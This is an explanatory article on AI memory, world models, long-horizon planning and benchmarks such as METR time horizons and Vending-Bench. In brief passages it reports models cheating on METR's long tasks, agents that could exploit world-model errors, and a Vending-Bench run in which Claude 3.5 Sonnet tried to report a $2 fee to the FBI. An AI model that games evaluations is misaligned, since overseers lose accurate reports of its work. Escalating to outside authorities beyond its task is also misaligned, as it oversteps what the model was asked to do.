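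Engram, DeepSeek's other memory design, stores a different kind of information. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) presents it as a way to look up fixed knowledge instead of computing it. A hash function turns the last two, three or four tokens, such as the parts of a famous name, into row numbers in large tables. Each row holds numbers that the model learned in training. A gate then adjusts how much of this information the model uses based on the context, because the same phrase can mean different things.

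DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 48 of these tables, each with about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, or 196 billion numbers in total. The tokens alone determine the row, so the software can fetch it in advance from ordinary computer memory. The tables can therefore store facts without occupying scarce high-bandwidth memory. But nothing a user tells the model changes the tables, so Engram doesn't provide the kind of memory that Hassabis found missing.

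### Dividing a long text among several calls

A model can also leave a long text outside its window and read it in parts. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab at MIT stored the text as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text or split it up, calls itself on the pieces, and then uses the answers, so no single call has to hold the whole text. Zhang and his colleagues reported good results on inputs of more than 10 million tokens.

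The method suits questions that need a little information from everywhere, which similarity search handles badly, but it can lose information when it combines the answers. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trained a model to divide documents among agents in a similar way. On a task that asked for the most common words in a document, the model combined the results in a way that lost information, and its score fell as the document grew. For example, if ten agents each report only the five most common words in their part, they will all leave out a word that comes sixth in every part, even though it may be the most common overall.

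### Are larger windows and retrieval enough?

There is more reason for optimism than Hassabis's phrase "brute force" suggests. By September 2026 a model could find passages in a million tokens almost without error, compression had cut the storage needed by a factor of hundreds, and retrieval could search collections of any size. When Tan said a million tokens was already plenty, Hassabis agreed that it was enough for most things the context window should be used for.

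Keeping everything has an advantage over a brain-like memory, because the system can wait for the question before deciding what matters. An assistant that stores only what seems important probably won't record where someone put their keys, since it can't know whether anyone will ask. If storage is cheap, it can keep that detail without having to predict whether it will be needed.

This case holds up fairly well for mostly textual work. The remaining weakness is combining many facts, which a new kind of memory might not fix. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on CorpusQA rose from 15.5 to 60.5 just from reasoning longer about what was already in its context window.

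Reading a month of video, or 1.4 billion tokens, once would cost about $14,000 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens. Split into parts of 100,000 tokens, it would take 14,000 calls. Retrieval would be far cheaper for finding lost keys, but not for noticing that someone's father has been walking more slowly, since no single moment shows it. An assistant could instead write a running description of the video. At 50 words a minute, a month would come to roughly 2 million tokens, only twice the size of today's large context windows. But the assistant would have to decide what to record before it knew the question, which would take the judgement about importance that Hassabis wants from a memory system.

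Larger windows also don't address Hassabis's complaint that they store wrong information. If someone changes jobs, both the old and the new employer stay in the store, and a similarity search can return either. Dates help with a simple fact like that, but they help less when a person's opinion shifts gradually, or when an agent wrote a mistaken conclusion in its notes and later work relied on it. LongMemEval, a test that Di Wu and colleagues published in 2024, includes questions about facts that change during a long series of chats. Its longest histories have about 1.5 million tokens, which at Hassabis's rate is half an hour of video.

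## Models of how the physical world behaves

When Stebbings asked on 20VC where AI had fallen behind expectations, Hassabis first described where it was ahead. He named video models and Genie, a Google DeepMind world model that generates worlds a user can move around in. According to *Demis Hassabis*, he would have been "pretty amazed" to see it five or ten years earlier. Later in the interview, he gave world models as his example of what might still be missing.

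Both can be true because generating a convincing world is different from planning in one. In Davos, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that video generators have a kind of intuitive physics, meaning a rough model of how liquids and objects behave, though he admitted it wasn't accurate. The world model he considered essential for long-term planning would have to capture mechanics and causality. A robot would use it to simulate many ways of doing a task before moving.

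### Predicting the effect of an action

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The model gives a probability to each possible next state because the same action can have different outcomes. To look further ahead, a system feeds a predicted state back into the model with another imagined action.

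An ordinary video generator has no action input $a_t$. It continues a clip in whatever way is likely, which can confuse causes with signs. Someone who only watches a street could predict wet pavement quite well from umbrellas opening just beforehand, but opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain. A planner has to know what its own actions would cause, and the surest way to learn that is from data that include actions and their results.

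Most video has no labels for the actions in it, so the first Genie, which Jake Bruce and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2024, had to infer them. One network assigned one of eight codes to the change between successive frames of a video game. Another predicted the new frame from the earlier ones and the code. Eight codes are too few to describe a whole frame, so the networks learned to use them for what the earlier frames didn't reveal, which was mostly the player's move.

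World models differ in what they treat as the state.

| Kind | What it predicts | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generation | The next image in full | Genie | Spends most of its effort on visual detail |
| Abstract prediction | A compact description of the next image | V-JEPA 2 | May leave out something that matters |
| Control | Whatever helps an agent choose actions that earn reward | MuZero, Dreamer | Usually covers one environment at a time |

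The kinds overlap, and the newest Dreamer can also generate video. The choice between them matters because one second of 720p video at 24 frames a second consists of about 66 million numbers, and a robot reaching for a cup needs hardly any of them.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the term "world model" in a 2018 paper, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. A year later, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented MuZero. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, was given the rules of chess and Go, so it could work out exactly what each move would do. MuZero had to learn the effects of moves. It turned the board into a list of numbers, predicted how a move would change them, and used the new numbers to predict the reward, the likely outcome of the game and a good next move. MuZero was trained only to make those three predictions accurately, so the numbers didn't have to resemble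 a board. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on Atari games. But a model that learns only what matters for winning at Go is of no use for anything else, and the later systems are designed to learn from much broader data.

### Genie and the problem of drift

Genie 2, from December 2024, ran at up to 360p and allowed a few kinds of action for 10 to 20 seconds, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025). Genie 3 followed eight months later and ran at 720p and 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported in *Genie 3* that the model's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory went back as far as one minute.

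Genie 3 generates each frame from the text description, the frames so far and the user's actions, without relying on an explicit 3D model of its world. Any mistake therefore becomes part of the input for later frames. Suppose each frame had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a lasting mistake, such as an extra window on a house. At 24 frames a second, 24% of one-minute visits would be free of such mistakes, and only 6% of two-minute visits. For nine out of ten two-minute visits to be free of them, the rate would have to fall to about one in 27,000 frames.

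Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026), it generates sound as well as pictures, lets users change a scene by typing, and keeps the scene consistent for up to two minutes, "double Genie 3's limit". 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) explains that the comparison is with the version of Genie 3 that the public could try, which *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) said was limited to 60 seconds. Google had said Genie 3 managed several minutes, so the published durations are a poor measure of progress between the two models.

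A language model now helps keep Genie's events in order. Gemini 3.8 Flash splits a request into steps, monitors the frames as Genie 4 generates them, and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes. 凤凰网 gives the example of a fire on a kitchen stove, which should lead to smoke, then sprinklers, then people reacting. A purely generative model can produce plausible frames but show these events in the wrong order.

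Details in Genie's generated worlds still change when they shouldn't. Viewers of Google's own demonstration clips noticed a castle tower change from square to round and a motorcyclist acquire a helmet, although the prompt had specified a rider without one. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collected these observations and contrasted Genie with a game engine, which stores whether a door is locked and doesn't have to generate that detail again when the player returns. The observations are informal, but Google also acknowledges that objects can change during longer sessions.

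Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan got access to Genie 4 on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Though subscribers can use it for entertainment, the Genie team told heise online that it was thinking mostly of robotics and of simulating disasters (*Like 2021 with LLMs*). DeepMind has had one of its agents pursue goals inside Genie 3 worlds. The agent could mostly just move around, because Genie 3 supported few other actions, and the model struggled to simulate several independent characters at once. For training robots, those limits are more serious than a tower that changes shape. Nobody has yet shown that skills learned in Genie 4 carry over to a real machine.

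### Practising inside a model of Minecraft

Dreamer, a series of agents that learn inside their own world models, offers better evidence that practice in an imagined world can help. Its standard challenge is to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. They have to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to get stone, and eventually make an iron pickaxe before they can mine a diamond. A system that learns only from finding diamonds would almost never find one by chance.

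An earlier version learned by playing, without any human examples. All the agents trained for *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) found diamonds within 100 million steps, which is up to 58 days of continuous play at 20 steps a second. That much trial and error is acceptable in a game, but a robot learning the same way would probably break itself or something else.

Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft without playing the actual game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a world model with 2 billion weights, of which 400 million are in a tokenizer that compresses each frame and 1.6 billion are in a network that predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's keyboard and mouse actions. The training data were 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview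 of the field. The agent first learned to imitate these players, then practised in the world model, using reinforcement learning with imagined rewards.

This made Dreamer 4 the first agent to get diamonds purely from recorded play. It did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned offline, using a hundredth of the data. It also beat agents that only imitated people, so it must have learned something from the imagined practice that it did not learn from copying the recordings.

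But Dreamer 4 got a diamond in fewer than 1% of attempts. Its world model takes in only 192 frames at a time, or less than ten seconds of play, while a 20-minute search for a diamond lasts about 24,000. Dreamer 4 gets around this by practising short stretches while a second network estimates how much reward each situation is likely to lead to later. If holding an iron pickaxe tends to lead to diamonds, getting the pickaxe becomes valuable in itself. But the world model retains no record of where a cave appeared a minute ago. It also runs more slowly than earlier Dreamer models, so each hour of imagined practice takes more computing time.

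Recorded play also contains few examples of what happens when someone does something pointless, such as hitting iron ore with their bare hands, because people rarely do. A model trained on it may predict the results wrongly, so an agent practising in the model might exploit the error and learn a trick that fails in the real game.

### Planning without generating pictures

V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, doesn't generate images at all. The last four letters stand for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", a design that LeCun proposed for planning. An encoder $E$ turns an image $x_t$ into a list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ estimates what the list will be after action $a_t$. Training reduces the error

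$$\left\lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \right\rVert$$

The encoder can leave out details that it can't predict, such as the exact pattern of ripples in a glass of water. But it could also turn every image into the same list, a failure researchers call collapse, in which the error is zero but the model has learned nothing.

Meta trained its model in two stages. In the first, it hid parts of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained an encoder and a predictor to estimate the encoded version of the missing parts. A slowly changing copy of the encoder supplied the correct answers, which helped Meta avoid collapse by making it harder for the networks to settle on a constant output. In the second stage, Meta froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings that included the robot's actions.

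To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the result. The system predicts the outcomes of many possible movements and picks the one whose outcome is closest to the encoded goal picture. It carries out the first step, looks again and repeats. V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to choose each action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated images. Even at that speed, a task with 20 actions would involve more than five minutes of waiting.

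The robots picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65–80% of trials, depending on the object. People had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the result for these tasks, so they did part of the planning. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position.

Researchers extended the approach in several ways in 2026. *RoboJEPA* keeps Meta's encoder but trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations. *Slot-JEPA* divides a scene into separate objects and predicts how each will change. In simulated tests with a robot arm, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a better predictor raised its success rate to 58.3%, closing a little under half of the gap.

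The difference was greatest when the arm had to put an object in a particular place. V-JEPA 2.1 never succeeded, while *Slot-JEPA* succeeded in 76.7% of attempts. One likely reason is that comparing whole pictures gives small objects little weight. If the arm covers ten times as much of the picture as a cup, the system can get close to the goal picture by moving the arm to the right position and leaving the cup behind.

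A predictor that gives only one answer also handles uncertainty badly. If a ball balanced on a ridge could roll left or right, the single prediction with the lowest average squared error is that it stays in the middle. *VJEPA* (2026), a different project with a similar name, predicts a range of possible outcomes instead. According to the survey, this has worked only in theory and in toy experiments.

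### Does realistic video show an understanding of physics?

Physics-IQ, a test that Saman Motamed and colleagues published in 2025, measures whether video models predict what really happens. The team filmed 66 kinds of event, such as a row of dominoes falling. Each model received either the first three seconds or a single frame, and had to generate the next five seconds. Real events don't repeat exactly, so the team filmed each one twice and defined a score of 100% as the agreement between the two recordings.

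No model in the original study reached 30%. Realism was a poor guide to physical accuracy. OpenAI's Sora made the videos that were hardest to tell from real ones, but it had one of the lowest physics scores.

Scores rose quickly after that. The winning entry in a Physics-IQ competition in autumn 2025 reached about 63%. Jianhao Yuan and colleagues had a video model generate several continuations and used V-JEPA 2 to steer it towards the least surprising ones. The video model could evidently produce better physics than it usually did, but it needed another model to identify the better continuations.

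Surprise can also serve as a test. Psychologists show babies an object that seems to vanish behind a screen, and if the babies look longer, they take it as a sign that the babies expected the object to stay there. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested models with pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and checked which gave the higher prediction error. V-JEPA's error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, an established test. The same year, another Meta team made IntPhys 2, a harder version with more complex scenes. Most models did little better than guessing on it, while people were almost always right.

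Neither result explains what a model has learned. To investigate this, Bingyi Kang and colleagues in 2024 trained video generators on simple simulations of moving and colliding shapes, where they knew the exact laws. With more data and larger networks, predictions became almost perfect for situations like those in training, but stayed poor for speeds and sizes outside that range. When the team showed a blue ball to a model trained only on videos of red balls and blue squares, the model turned the ball into a blue square. It seems to have matched the ball to the most similar example it had seen, with colour counting for more than shape, and not to have learned that objects keep their shape when they move.

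Large commercial models are trained on far more than balls and squares, so fewer situations are new to them. That could make them useful even if they haven't learned general laws. But planning often involves simulating actions that nobody has filmed, and this kind of model is least reliable in those cases.

Google has not shown how Genie 4 does on such tests. Popular AI notes that Genie 4's launch examples include no physics benchmark that others could repeat, and suggests simple checks, such as repeatedly putting an object behind a wall, walking away and coming back. A collision that looks right in one clip is weak evidence that the model gets momentum right in hundreds of variations.

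### Is text enough?

Hassabis argued for world models again in June 2026, in an interview with Albergotti at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. Albergotti asked whether the path to AGI ran through models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which write software and might soon improve themselves, or required the mix of text, images and video that Google uses. Hassabis replied that a complete AGI would also have to understand physical surroundings, according to The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. He gave robots and assistants on smart glasses as the reason. Albergotti said he would take that as a "no", according to a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026).

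Part of his argument comes from neuroscience. In his doctoral research, he found that patients who had lost their memory after damage to the hippocampus also had trouble imagining the future. He concluded that the brain uses the same machinery to rebuild the past and to simulate what might happen. The month before Cannes, he told Semafor that he could picture AI systems planning in images instead of text. He also said that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was testing models that would let a car simulate dangerous situations.

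The opposing view is that text describes the world so thoroughly that a model must learn how the world works to predict the text. Some direct evidence supports this. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the numbers inside the network. When they edited those numbers to represent a different board, the model changed its next moves to fit that board, so it was evidently using them.

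The abilities of language models also count in favour of text. Models have gone much further since January, when Hassabis dismissed their solutions to Erdős problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, as far from true invention. Genie 4 also relies on Gemini to make sure that a kitchen fire is followed by smoke and sprinklers.

But good predictions can come from a bad model of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a network trained on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. Its routes were almost always valid, yet the street map that its answers implied was full of roads that don't exist. When the team closed 1% of the streets, so that the network had to find detours, the share of valid routes dropped to 67%. The video generators that confused balls with squares failed in much the same way, so the weakness isn't specific to text.

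Robotics gives a more direct test. In 2023 Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and taught it to control a robot. It succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for their previous system, because it could recognise objects and follow instructions that never appeared in the robot data. But it learned no new movements from the web, only new uses for the ones in its robot data, which suggests that text helps a robot much more with what to do than with how to move.

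Two more recent results are consistent with this, though neither is a clean test. For Dreamer 4, researchers found that an agent imitating Minecraft players did better when it started from the world model than when it started from Gemma 3, a general model that Google trained on text and images. The world model had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from Minecraft itself.

*La-JEPA* (2026), published in November, trains compact robot controllers to predict in an abstract space. On 20 simulated tasks, it succeeded 95.2% of the time. A rival system that also has this kind of world model, but is built on a pretrained language model, succeeded 79.9% of the time. When the scenes varied at random, the scores fell to 56.5% and 36.9%. Training La-JEPA on 30 additional tasks lowered its score in the varied scenes to 49.9%. Since both systems have a world model, the comparison doesn't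 show that having one helps, but it does show that building on a language model doesn't guarantee better control. Neither system performed well in varied scenes, and simulated robots are easier to control than real ones.

Whether AGI needs a model of the physical world depends partly on how AGI is defined. Hassabis includes the physical skill of athletes, so a system that can't move a body wouldn't meet his definition. Larsen's definition covers only digital settings, so a system might meet it without being able to predict how a cup will fall. Few leading models now learn from text alone, so the practical disagreement is about how much video and robot data they need, and whether predicting the physical world should be central to their training.

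An AI system can also use a separate simulator. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects "hybrid world models" in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a simulated world, according to Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). For a bridge or a satellite, a language model can write and run an ordinary physics simulation. That doesn't work for cells, economies or a cluttered kitchen, because nobody has a complete set of equations for them. Hassabis argues that AI will have to learn those simulators from data.

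Albergotti had asked which route would lead to AGI, but Hassabis described what the finished system must be able to do. A model that works only in text and code might still come first and then help researchers build the world model it lacks. Training that world model would require recordings of the physical world, though if V-JEPA 2 is typical, only a small part of them would have to come from robots.

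## Planning and reasoning over long tasks

Even a system with a perfect model of the world would have to choose among an enormous number of possible actions. Hassabis told Stebbings that current systems plan poorly over long horizons, "many years into the future", according to *Demis Hassabis*. At Davos, he gave the example of someone who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. He told Kantrowitz that AI systems could make short-term plans "over one timescale", but not plans like that.

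At Y Combinator, Hassabis described a failure in a much shorter plan. He sometimes plays chess against Gemini and reads the reasoning it writes before each move. According to StationLM, Gemini sometimes considers a move, identifies it as a blunder, can't find a better one and plays it anyway. A move is only a blunder if a better one exists, so Gemini evaluated the move correctly but didn't search widely enough for alternatives. He thought one or two tweaks might be enough to fix such failures.

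### Reasoning in writing

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits how hard a question it can answer immediately. Writing out the steps helps because each step enters the context window, where the model can build on it. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, the model can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 4,042. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google raised a large model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57% by first showing it a few worked examples.

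Reasoning models learn to write useful steps through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published one of the clearest accounts of this in January 2025, for a model called R1-Zero. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and software checks each final result. In the simplest case an answer earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

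$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 answers are right, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Nobody grades the individual steps, but habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result, become more common. R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

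If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. When a model solves a task only once in a thousand attempts, this happens to 98% of groups. Many long tasks start out that hard. Long tasks also take longer to produce a reward. Developers can train a model on an hour of programming millions of times, but they can't do that with a ten-year career plan, which would take ten years to produce one reward.

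### Searching through possible moves

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has a systematic way of looking for alternatives to a bad move. Its neural network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. It also estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program uses these numbers to explore a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

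$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result the search has found after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for that move, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries across all moves. The constant $c$ controls how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates $Q$ for every move on the path. After hundreds of rounds, the program plays the move it tried most often. This method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search.

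Suppose the network gives a tempting move a probability of 0.6 and a quieter one 0.1, and $c$ is 1. After ten tries, the search has found that the tempting move loses, so its $Q$ is −0.8 and its total is −0.63. The quieter move counts as a draw until the search tries it, so its total is 0.32 and the search tries it next. A written chain of reasoning has no such rule, and the model can return to the first move just because it is already in the text.

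Hassabis told the Y Combinator audience that Google was revisiting these older ideas, including Monte Carlo tree search, at a larger scale. He also suggested monitoring a model's reasoning and intervening partway through, because models often seemed to overthink and go in loops.

Tree search is hard to apply directly to language. A chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 tokens at every step. It is also hard to judge whether a half-finished argument is going well. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1 and gave it up for these reasons.

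Tree search works much better when a computer can check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies each line, so a line of proof can serve as a move in the tree. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Planning in the physical world would require a learned world model to predict what each action does.

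### Choosing subgoals

With 10 options at each step, a 20-step plan has $10^{20}$ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. If the planner has a fixed subgoal every five steps, it can search each of the four stretches separately. That leaves $4 \times 10^5$ sequences, which the same computer could check in less than a millisecond.

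This assumes that the planner already has the right subgoals. Suppose instead that it has 100 candidates for each of the three intermediate subgoals, while the fourth is still the final goal. There are then 100 possible first stretches, 10,000 second ones, 10,000 third ones and 100 last ones. Checking every sequence within these 20,200 stretches would take about two seconds, so choosing from a list still takes little computation. The hard part is finding good subgoals to put on the list, out of all the situations a plan could pass through.

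A degree is a useful subgoal because it leads to many jobs, and someone can choose it without knowing which lectures they will attend. Recognising this requires knowing how education and employers work, which helps explain why Hassabis linked long-term planning to world models.

Language models have an advantage here, since their training text includes many descriptions of how people divide up work. Many agents now write a list of subtasks and give some of them to other agents. In April, Hassabis said he saw people running dozens of agents for 40 hours, but hadn't yet seen output that justified the effort. By September, early testers at the newsletter Latent.Space reported that GPT-6 Astra could direct other agents, assess their work, and stay coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread, enough to fill a million-token context window thousands of times. This was their impression, not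 a controlled measurement.

### How errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$ and any mistake ruins the result, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. The number of steps at which success falls to half is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

At 99% reliability per step, the longest task a model can finish half the time is about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693 steps. This tenfold increase comes from an improvement that might look minor on a test of single steps.

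Finding and fixing mistakes has the same effect. A model that makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it also reaches 693 steps.

Saved checkpoints help even more. At 99% reliability per step, a 1,000-step task succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts if nobody checks the work. But a 20-step stretch succeeds 82% of the time. If a perfect test follows each stretch and the agent can retry from the last checkpoint, it eventually finishes the task, after about 1,220 steps on average. Programmers work roughly like this when they test their code and save each working version.

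Real tests miss errors, though, and an agent that has misunderstood a task may check its work against the same misunderstanding. Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the facts for a simple task, so they only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when their earlier errors were in the context window. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each step largely avoided it.

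Many long plans can't be restarted from an earlier point. Someone who finds out after four years that they chose the wrong degree can't get those years back, even if they change course.

### The length of tasks that models can finish

METR tracks progress on long tasks by comparing AI agents with people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a reason for using task length, which was that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. METR times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that can be written as

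$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when $t = h$, so $h$ is called its 50% time horizon. It measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI can run. The 80% horizon is shorter. If $\beta$ is 1, it is a quarter of $h$.

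| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the others. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from The Information's coverage, that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every 7 months (METR, 2026).

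Progress has been faster than even informed forecasters predicted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 got halfway there within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 24 hours in September.

The individual figures are very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the version of the test it was using then, and had estimated the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on those long tasks, because of cheating.

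METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, which could change the doubling time.

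Equal increases in the horizon don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the growth before 2025 look less impressive, but not the growth since then, which was all above 30 minutes.

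The larger doubt is whether the results carry over to work that software can't check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning can use automatic checks.

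Data from inside the companies show a much wider gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best model in September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found on its own staff's research tasks and 177 times the one Google found, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared each result with the estimate for the same model, the ratios were still 33 and 41.

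Some of that gap could come from tasks that were impossible as given, an objection Naam discusses. If errors occur at a constant rate and 15% of tasks are impossible, the measured 80% horizon is about a quarter of what it would be without them. At 19% it is an eighteenth, and at 20% it falls to zero. Without knowing the share of impossible tasks, it is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects poor planning. But OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Hong (2026) also found, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

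### Unfamiliar games and open problems

ARC-AGI-3 tests planning when the agent isn't told the goal. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to try things to work out the rules and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

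GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on one with an adapter for OpenAI's models, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz.

The standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted score is better evidence of what the whole system can do. The adapted score also shows that the model's weights were already good enough to solve the games efficiently. Both scores are much higher than those from March. If a system explores an unfamiliar game and then wins it in about as few moves as a person would, it is planning, at least over the length of a game.

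Mathematics provides evidence about much longer chains of reasoning. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The mathematician Gil Kalai discussed the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. According to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

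A long proof is a kind of hierarchical plan. Mathematicians divide a theorem into smaller results, called lemmas, and prove each one. Choosing useful lemmas is much like choosing subgoals, and a single wrong step can invalidate everything that depends on it. Systems that solve problems requiring such proofs can reason at length and at several levels, so AI can now plan over more than one timescale, at least in mathematics.

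But failed attempts do unusually little harm in mathematics. An AI system can try thousands of approaches at once and discard the ones that fail, and Lean can check a finished proof line by line. The rules also stay the same while the system works. A company planning a new product gets one attempt, and the market changes while the company works on it.

### A year of simulated business

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench in 2025 to test whether agents stay coherent over long periods. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep its decisions consistent over thousands of messages.

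In the first version, the best model made more money on average than the one person who tried it, but every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its business as closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. The failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

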